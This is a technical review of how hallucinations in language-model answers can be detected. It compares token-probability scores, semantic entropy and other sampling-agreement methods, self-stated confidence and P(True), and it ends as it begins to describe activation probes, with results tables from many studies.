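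The results come from short English answers by three small open models and may not carry over to larger models, long answers or answers based on retrieved documents. The researchers tried only one number of candidates, 100, and the judge that graded the answers, Qwen2.5 14B, belongs to the same family as one of the models it graded. They also did not compare their score with sequence probability, so the study doesn't show that scoring the first token works better than scoring the whole of a short answer. The method also does not reliably catch confident errors.

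The method also depends on the first token being informative. If a model begins with "The author was", the first token doesn't indicate whom it will name. Even a first name may not identify the person, because two people can share it.

### Who can see the probabilities?

All of these scores require token probabilities, which the leading commercial models increasingly don't provide. In 2023, OpenAI's web interface for GPT-3 could display each token's probability, as a screenshot in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) shows. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities, the form in which providers usually report token probabilities.

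The rule for the rest of the GPT-6 family depends on reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove log probabilities from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting some models don't offer. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

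Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since reported losing them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user quotes an error message that the newer model doesn't support log probabilities, which had worked until that day. Another user, J_Kvt, could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). These reports concern Gemini 3 models, so they don't show whether Gemini 4 provides log probabilities.

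| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, as OpenAI's guide implies |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to users |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Open models on the user's own hardware | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |

An API that returns some token probabilities may still return too few for some scores. First-token confidence uses 100 candidates, while a developer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* shows a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano, an older model without reasoning. Fadeeva and colleagues found that cutting their own method from ten candidates to five lowered its AUROC by 0.02.

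Reasoning would cause difficulties even if providers disclosed everything. If a model concludes in its reasoning that the heating value of coke is 28.0, it will probably give "28.0" a probability close to 1 when it writes the final answer, whether or not the figure is right. Any doubt would have to show up earlier, in the reasoning.

A user of a closed model can still have an open model assign probabilities to the finished text, but plain token probability worked poorly when Yeh and colleagues tested this.

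## What does agreement among repeated answers show?

A model usually gives the same answer each time it is asked about a fact it has learned, but its answers often vary when it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues give the example of the drug sotorasib in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). When asked the same question about the drug's target, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

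A detector measures this variation by generating several more answers to the same question and scoring how well the answers agree. A setting called temperature controls how random the answers are. The model almost always outputs its most probable token when the temperature is near zero, and it outputs less probable tokens more often as the temperature rises.

A model can repeat the same error, so agreement among its answers doesn't prove that they are true. The methods differ mainly in how they decide whether two answers agree.

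### From matching words to comparing meanings

Suppose someone asks a model who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. It answers "Taylor Hackford", and the detector then samples five more answers:

- It was Taylor Hackford.
- Taylor Hackford directed it.
- The director was Taylor Hackford.
- Sidney Lumet.
- Joel Schumacher.

The simplest score is the exact match rate, the share of sampled answers identical to the original. Here it is 0 out of 5, although three of the five answers name the same person. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend this score only for questions whose answers have one fixed form, such as a number. A summary can be worded in so many acceptable ways that its exact match rate means little.

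In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales applied the idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people and other subjects, and sampled 20 more passages on each. Their method compares every sentence of the original with every sampled passage. They tried several ways to make the comparison, including these:

- Look for the word in the sentence that appears least often in the samples.
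- Have an entailment model estimate how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence, and average the results.
- Ask ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, and average the results.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. This measure combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of target sentences that are flagged. Flagging sentences at random gives a score equal to the percentage of sentences that are targets.

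| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Least frequent word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Asking ChatGPT | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The scores in the middle column look high partly because most sentences contained errors, but both methods that compare meanings still clearly beat GPT-3's token probabilities. When the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, ChatGPT's score for finding errors barely changed, at 93.6, but its score for finding correct sentences rose to 73.1.

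Asking ChatGPT is expensive because checking each sentence of a passage against 20 samples took about 160 questions for a passage of about eight sentences. The entailment model makes as many comparisons, but it is much smaller and did almost as well, so the researchers suggest it may be the most practical choice.

For short answers, Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, use an entailment model in a similar way. It compares the original answer y with each sampled answer ỹⱼ in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which text comes first. If c is the probability of a contradiction and m is the number of sampled answers, the average non-contradiction score is:

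$$\text{NCP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \frac{c(y,\tilde{y}_j) + c(\tilde{y}_j,y)}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the entailment model gives an average contradiction probability of 0.02 for each of the three answers that name Hackford and 0.95 for each of the other two. The score is then (3 × 0.98 + 2 × 0.05) / 5, or about 0.61. One weakness is that neutral answers count as agreement. "An American film-maker" doesn't contradict "Taylor Hackford", so it would raise the score without supporting the name.

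### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy, the spread of the sampled answers over different meanings, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" on its own implies nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris".
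3. Group the answers by meaning. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If it finds no match, the answer starts a new group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

P(C) is the probability of group C. If token probabilities are available, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Otherwise, it uses each group's share of the answers, and this version is called discrete semantic entropy. The two versions performed similarly in the researchers' tests.

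The six answers about *The Devil's Advocate* form groups of 4, 1 and 1. Their shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.87 with natural logarithms. To turn this into a confidence score, Bouchard and Chauhan divide it by its maximum and subtract the result from 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\log(m+1)} = 1 - \frac{0.87}{\log 6} = 0.52$$

The maximum is log 6 because there are six answers, the original and five samples. The confidence would be 1 if all six agreed and 0 if each had a different meaning.

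This score is calculated from the whole set of answers, so it doesn't depend on which one the user saw. If the original answer had been "Sidney Lumet" and the other five had included all four mentions of Hackford, the confidence would still be 0.52. The non-contradiction score would fall from 0.61 to about 0.05, because all five samples would contradict the original. Semantic entropy is therefore useful for identifying questions that make a model guess, but it can't be used to pick the best answer from a set.

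Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B correctly answered "1 October 1998". Two of the sampled answers shown gave the full date and one gave only the year. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the program put the year-only answer in a separate group and flagged the correct answer.

### The *Nature* study

The paper by Farquhar and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in June 2024 and made semantic entropy a standard baseline. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. The researchers left out any passages that came with the questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

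Each model gave one answer at low temperature, which GPT-4 graded against the reference answer, and ten at a temperature of 1 for the entropy. GPT-3.5 tested for entailment. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with the sampled answers and some graded examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
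| Activation probe trained on graded answers | 0.687 |

Grouping answers by meaning improved on ungrouped entropy by 0.10, which shows how much differences in wording had interfered with detection. Semantic entropy was also consistent, with average scores from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve in larger models, so its disadvantage may be smaller today.

The researchers designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary errors, but the test counted every wrong answer, including those a model repeats consistently. They therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. But 0.790 is the relevant figure for a user who wants to catch all false answers.

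Later tests suggest that agreement is still informative in newer models. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind, chosen with hindsight:

| Model | Best score from sampled texts | Best score from one answer's token probabilities |
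|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.816 | 0.611 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.778 | 0.781 |

For the two OpenAI models, sampling was no better than token probabilities. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, token probabilities were little better than guessing, but sampling still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. One possible reason is that the Gemini 2.5 models can reason before they answer, so the probabilities of the final tokens may show little uncertainty. With sampling, the model reasons again for each new answer and can reach a different conclusion.

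### Scoring long answers

Two versions of a generated biography will rarely agree on every claim, so a single entropy for the whole text would show that something varies without identifying the doubtful claim. Generating each sentence again doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model might describe a person's family in one attempt and their profession in the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

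Their solution is to turn each claim into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into atomic claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

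One question for checking the false claim that Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949 might be "When was Lanny Flaherty born?" If the model gives three other dates, all different, those dates and the original form four groups, and the entropy for that question is log 4, or 1.39, the maximum. If the model repeats the false date each time, the entropy is 0.

The researchers tested this method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. The method had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to long texts. With only 45 false claims, it is hard to say how far the result would generalise. Most of the method's mistakes came from questions that did not address the main point of the claim.

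The method also takes a lot of computation. Each claim needs 18 new answers, so the 21 biographies needed 2,700, or about 129 each, in addition to the model calls for splitting the text and writing the questions. The long answers that Chauhan and colleagues tested averaged about 32 claims, so checking one this way would take about 576 short answers.

Sampling whole passages and checking each claim against them, as SelfCheckGPT does with sentences, takes less compute because the same samples can be used for every claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) combines this with semantic entropy. An entailment model classifies each of 25 sampled passages as supporting a claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and the score is the entropy across those three groups. This score can't distinguish a claim that all 25 passages support from one that they all contradict or that none of them mentions,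 because the entropy is zero in each case.

Chauhan and colleagues instead draw a network linking each claim to the sampled passages that support it, and give higher scores to more central claims. They tested this on answers about the world's largest rivers and about edible mushrooms, using Wikipedia to label the claims. Even a classifier trained on labelled claims to combine these scores with the model's self-assessments reached an AUROC of only 0.71 for GPT-4o on rivers. On SimpleQA, the best combination of scores reached 0.87 for the same model.

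### When every answer forms its own group

Semantic entropy can fail even on answers much shorter than a biography. The longer an answer is, the more likely it is to include a detail that the others lack, and strict two-way entailment then puts it in a separate group. If all ten answers are in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is log 10, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common.

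Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups. Their method drops the groups and measures the similarity f between every pair of the n answers:

$$\text{SNNE} = -\frac{\log S_1 + \cdots + \log S_n}{n}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i,\,a_j)/\tau}$$

Sᵢ is higher when answer i resembles the others, τ is a scaling constant, usually 1, and f measures word overlap by default. Near-paraphrases give large values of f and therefore a low uncertainty score, even if an entailment model would separate them. The average AUROC on five question-answering datasets rose from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 for four other models.

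The improvement was larger for one-sentence summaries and email subject lines written by Phi-3-mini. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of how much average quality improves as the system discards its least certain outputs. But quality meant similarity to a reference summary, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method detects false statements. The researchers left texts of several sentences for future work.

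*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric score instead of grouping answers. An embedding model converts each answer into a point, with similar meanings close together, and the score depends on the volume the points span. The method's most favourable result was for GPT-4o mini on K-QA, a set of medical questions with long answers, where its AUROC was 0.677, compared with 0.505 for semantic entropy. For Qwen3 8B, semantic entropy did better on the same questions (0.725 compared with 0.698), and on another medical dataset it did better for three of the four models.

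### Asking the question in different words

The wording of a question may bias all of a model's sampled answers in the same way. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this effect by having a model rephrase each question three times and sampling eight answers to each version.

They also changed how the program groups the answers. It first merges identical answers, then those with very similar embeddings, and uses an entailment model only for the rest. Finally, it reconsiders borderline cases. The researchers tested the two changes separately on 500 questions from each dataset, without accompanying passages. The table gives AUROC:

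| Method | SQuAD, Llama 3 8B | SQuAD, Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| Rephrasing only | 0.751 | 0.633 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| New grouping only | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| Both | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.887 |

Rephrasing the questions on its own lowered the score on SQuAD and raised it only slightly on TriviaQA. The new grouping helped in all four cases. With it, rephrasing added about 0.05 for Qwen3 but almost nothing for Llama. This is probably because rephrased questions produce answers with more varied wording, which helps only if the program can still recognise answers with the same meaning.

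Semantic entropy and the full method did worse when the prompt included the passage containing the answer. On SQuAD, semantic entropy fell to 0.61 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen3, and the full method scored only 0.71 for both models.

### When the answers hardly vary

The opposite problem arises when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each question in SQuAD. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. Better grouping can't help in these cases because the answers don't vary.

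The researchers therefore trained the model to vary its answers. In the first stage, it learned from several paraphrases of each correct answer. In the second, it learned to prefer lists of varied answers to repetitive ones. All the examples in a list had the same meaning, so the training encouraged only different wording. But the meanings of the model's answers also began to vary, mainly where the model was wrong.

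The table shows AUROC and the share of correct answers on TriviaQA. Ordinary fine-tuning is a control without the paraphrases:

| Model | AUROC before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Both diversity stages | Correct before | Correct after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.772 | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.810 | 69.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.839 | 58.8% | 52.8% |

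Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about two thirds of Qwen's large gain. The models also answered fewer questions correctly, which is a serious drawback even if more errors can be spotted. Using the second stage alone seems better, since it raised Llama's AUROC to 0.816 and left its accuracy at 69.5%.

Li, Dai and Li also measured the share of hallucinations that escaped detection at a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers. On NQ-Open, 33.7% escaped before the training and 19.0% after its first stage. On SQuAD, the share was 30.3% before and 22.4% after. They report that a fine-tuned model's entropy can also predict errors by the original model, so an operator with access to the model's weights could keep the original for answering and use the fine-tuned copy only for scoring.

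### What repeated answers cost

A detector that samples ten extra answers makes the model generate roughly eleven times as much text. If the model reasons before answering, it normally has to repeat the reasoning for each sample. Requesting the samples in parallel saves time, but the operator still pays for them.

Comparing the answers adds less computation, and the amount depends on how much they differ. For ten answers, semantic entropy needs 18 entailment checks if they all agree (nine comparisons, each in both directions) and 90 if they all differ. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment-based scores where users need a fast response, but these were usually the best sampling scores in their tests. With 15 samples from Gemini 1.0 Pro, either non-contradiction or semantic entropy had the highest F1 of the sampling scores on each of the six datasets.

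Taking fewer samples often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *SelfCheckGPT*, cutting the number from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.76. Nguyen and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around ten answers when the temperature was low.

At too low a temperature, a model's answers can agree even when it is uncertain, and too much variation makes known facts look doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues got worse results at 0.5 and 2.0 than at values in between, and Tong and colleagues got their best results at 0.8. Farquhar and colleagues didn't find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. An operator who changes the temperature should still choose the threshold again, because the same question can then get a different score.

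A single answer may be enough when token probabilities are available. On short factual questions, Gabriel and Wang's first-token score did about as well as agreement among ten sampled answers. Another way to avoid repeated sampling is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations.

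## Can a model judge its own answer?

A detector can prompt the model to estimate how likely its first answer is to be correct, instead of sampling ten more answers. This takes less compute, but the estimate comes from the same memory as the answer.

### Three ways to ask

The prompts below use the question about coal coke, which the model answered with "28.0".

| Method | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
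| Stated confidence | What is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton? Give your answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct. | The number the model writes, such as 0.9 |
| P(True) | Question: What is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton? Proposed answer: 28.0. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? The proposed answer is: | The probability of the option "(A)" |
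| Verdict | The same question and proposed answer, then: Is this answer correct or incorrect, or are you unsure? Reply with one word. | For example, 1 for "correct", 0.5 for "unsure" and 0 for "incorrect" |

Stated confidence works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the number as ordinary text, writing "0.9" the same way it writes "28.0", and no separate calculation guarantees that the number reflects the probabilities behind the answer.

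P(True) uses the probability of a token instead of the token itself. If I is the request to choose between the two options, the score for an answer A to a question Q is:

$$P(\text{True}) = P(\text{"(A) True"} \mid Q, A, I)$$

Suppose the model gives "(A)" (true) a probability of 0.72 and "(B)" (false) 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. P(True) is then 0.72, or 0.80 if the scorer rescales the two options to add up to 1. This method avoids splitting probability among different phrasings of the answer, which happens when a scorer uses the answer's own token probabilities. If the provider doesn't disclose token probabilities, a scorer can ask the true-or-false question ten times and count how often the model replies "True".

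A verdict is the crudest of the three because so many answers get the same score. With two possible verdicts, the AUROC is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge passes and the share of wrong answers that it flags. A judge that passes 90% of correct answers and flags 50% of wrong ones has an AUROC of 0.70. Asking several times and averaging the verdicts gives a finer score.

The judge can also be a different model, which helps if it hasn't learned the same false fact.

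### From P(True) to stated confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested P(True) on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration much more than its AUROC.

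The researchers also found that models of every size judged small models' answers more easily than large models' answers. A model's own errors may be especially hard for it to judge because they are answers that it already rates as plausible.

Showing the model several sampled answers before it judged one of them improved its judgements of short answers, but helped less with long ones, such as computer programs. In one example, the model is given five sampled answers (Monroe, Jefferson twice, Adams and Washington) and has to judge whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States. This method combines self-assessment with agreement among answers, and Farquhar and colleagues later used it as a baseline to compare with semantic entropy.

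Most of these experiments used models that were trained only to predict text. Chatbots are trained further on human ratings, which tends to concentrate probability on the highest-rated responses and so distorts calibration. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether chatbots could simply state a probability.

They compared stated confidence with the model's own answer probabilities. Most providers didn't disclose token probabilities, so they estimated the answer probabilities from ten sampled answers, in effect comparing stated confidence with agreement among answers. The table gives their results for 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and the share of correct answers (lower is better). Selective accuracy is the average accuracy as a system accepts more answers, starting with the most confident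 (higher is better).

| Model | Calibration error: agreement | Calibration error: stated | Selective accuracy: agreement | Selective accuracy: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence had the lower calibration error for all five models, but it had the lower selective accuracy for three of them. (Selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are correct, so it isn't a pure measure of ranking.)

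Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, had a similarly mixed effect. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error from 0.201 to 0.056 but also lowered selective accuracy from 0.843 to 0.815.

### Good calibration with poor ranking

These results are compatible because a score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

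$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. If a model gets 90% of questions right and states a confidence of 0.9 every time, its calibration error is 0 but its AUROC is only 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration error for this reason.

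Real models come fairly close to this. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables, and four of them stated an average confidence between 95% and 99%. The fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 88.9% and was the only one whose confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812.

Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to score right answers above wrong ones. If a model assigns 0.99 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, an operator can use graded answers to correct 0.99 to 0.80. This correction can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, because they all still have the same score.

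*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers one explanation for the poor ranking. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first and stated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numerical confidence and 0.02 for token probabilities.

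Token probabilities were also better at separating right from wrong answers, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical confidence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. That readiness is still related to correctness, since all four models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones.

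### Why recent studies disagree

In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, stated confidence generally performed worse than agreement among answers, and it ranked question-answering responses less well than P(True) did on all four main models. Vazhentsev and colleagues, by contrast, found that a "verbalized" score was the best method that needs no training.

Much of this conflict arises because two procedures share one name. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a prompt with ten examples that asks for an explanation of one or two sentences, followed by a verdict of true or false rather than a number. They also compared this procedure with weaker alternatives, since they didn't test P(True) or repeated-answer methods, and token probabilities are less informative about claims from another source.

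It is less clear whether the examples and the explanation improved the verdicts. Kadavath and colleagues found that examples mainly improved calibration, and Tian and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from step-by-step reasoning before a stated confidence. Both results come from old models and somewhat different prompts, so they don't rule out a benefit. Settling the question would require running a number prompt and a verdict prompt on the same claims with the same model. The explanation does take extra time. On Ministral 8B, a verdict took about 250 milliseconds per claim, compared with 30 for sequence probability.

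Stronger models may judge better. GPT-4.1 did much better than the three small models in the same study, and in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model in each family had better confidence scores. But size alone isn't enough, because Kumaran got weak rankings from GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, which are far larger than the models Li and colleagues mainly used.

How well a model judges its own answers depends heavily on the type of question, even when the model and the prompt stay the same. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured an AUROC of 0.769 for Qwen2.5 32B on TriviaQA. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 0.522, barely better than guessing.

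Which method works better can also depend on the model. In the study of questions about tables, P(True) did better than stated confidence for other models, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash its AUROC was 0.507, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. An operator therefore needs to test both methods with the intended model and questions instead of relying on published averages.

### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

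Reasoning models usually do state their confidence better. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with non-reasoning counterparts of about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. These are three of the pairs on TriviaQA, with the non-reasoning model's result first:

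| Models | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 0.675, 0.777 |
| EXAONE 3.5 and EXAONE Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 0.749, 0.763 |

The models in each pair answered a similar share of questions correctly, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the gains. Calibration improved clearly in all three pairs, but ranking improved substantially only for GLM. Qwen2.5 gave a confidence level of around 85% or 95% for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range but rarely went below 55%.

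The researchers attribute the improvement to these models considering alternatives and revising their reasoning. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence in the answer "Cleisthenes" fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and removing the alternatives and revisions from the text made it worse.

In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. The researchers attribute this to a clue in the format. The non-reasoning models tended to output a confidence of 95% when their answer was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one.

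More reasoning doesn't always make a model better at judging its own answers. *ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The GPT-5 family scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's confidence can become inflated when the prompt tells it to reason step by step. Newer models weren't always better either. On *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

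When the model states its confidence also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before any reasoning, the model is estimating whether it will solve the problem, while afterwards it can take its particular answer into account. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on mathematics was 0.500 when it stated its confidence first and 0.791 when it answered first. The gains were modest for factual recall, probably because working through a problem can expose a mistake in arithmetic but not a false fact in memory.

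### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model can also learn to judge itself from graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer to a question. After training on trivia alone, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

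Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what such training teaches. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models predicted their accuracy before answering, without reasoning. The researchers measured the accuracy and consistency of each model's answers. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is calculated like Gabriel and Wang's first-token score, but over the answer options, so it is high whenever the model concentrates its probability on one option, correct or not.

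If a model assigns probability 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A good confidence score should be low here, but a score that follows consistency will be high.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data. Training may not account for the whole difference, because the "before" figure comes from percentages the models wrote and the "after" figure comes from a probe of their internal activations. The researchers also prompted chat-trained models without the usual chat formatting, which may have lowered the "before" figure.

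What the trained score measured depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5 9B, these were the correlations on unseen categories:

| Training and test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic categories were very similar, so the test questions resembled the training questions. The medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were further from the training data. On these topics, the score was far too high for many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. The score also never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options correctly.

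When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medicine questions, their scores also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the more the scores shifted from accuracy towards consistency. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn both how concentrated their own answer probabilities are, which they can use on any subject, and how well they perform on particular kinds of question, which doesn't carry over to others.

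An operator who wants a trained score to catch confident errors therefore needs graded answers to very similar questions. On unfamiliar subjects, the score mostly predicts what repeated sampling would show, but with less computation. The study covers only fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so larger models and models that reason before answering may learn something different.

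## What can be read from a model's internal activations?

A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, before it assigns a probability to its next token. An activation probe uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is correct. The model computes them anyway, so running a probe takes little extra computation. But most probes need graded answers for training, and they often do much worse on questions unlike those they trained on.

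### Hidden states and layers

A model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe how two components in each layer read the vector and add something to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector after layer l, then:

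$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The term "activations" also covers the numbers inside the two components. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

When a model answers the coal coke question with "28.0", the hidden state of the final "0" reflects the question and the digits before it, as well as the token itself. Usually no single number in that state represents "probably false", so a probe is trained to find a weighted combination of the numbers that differs between right and wrong answers.

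### Building a probe

1. Ask the model a few thousand questions with known answers, and save its replies.
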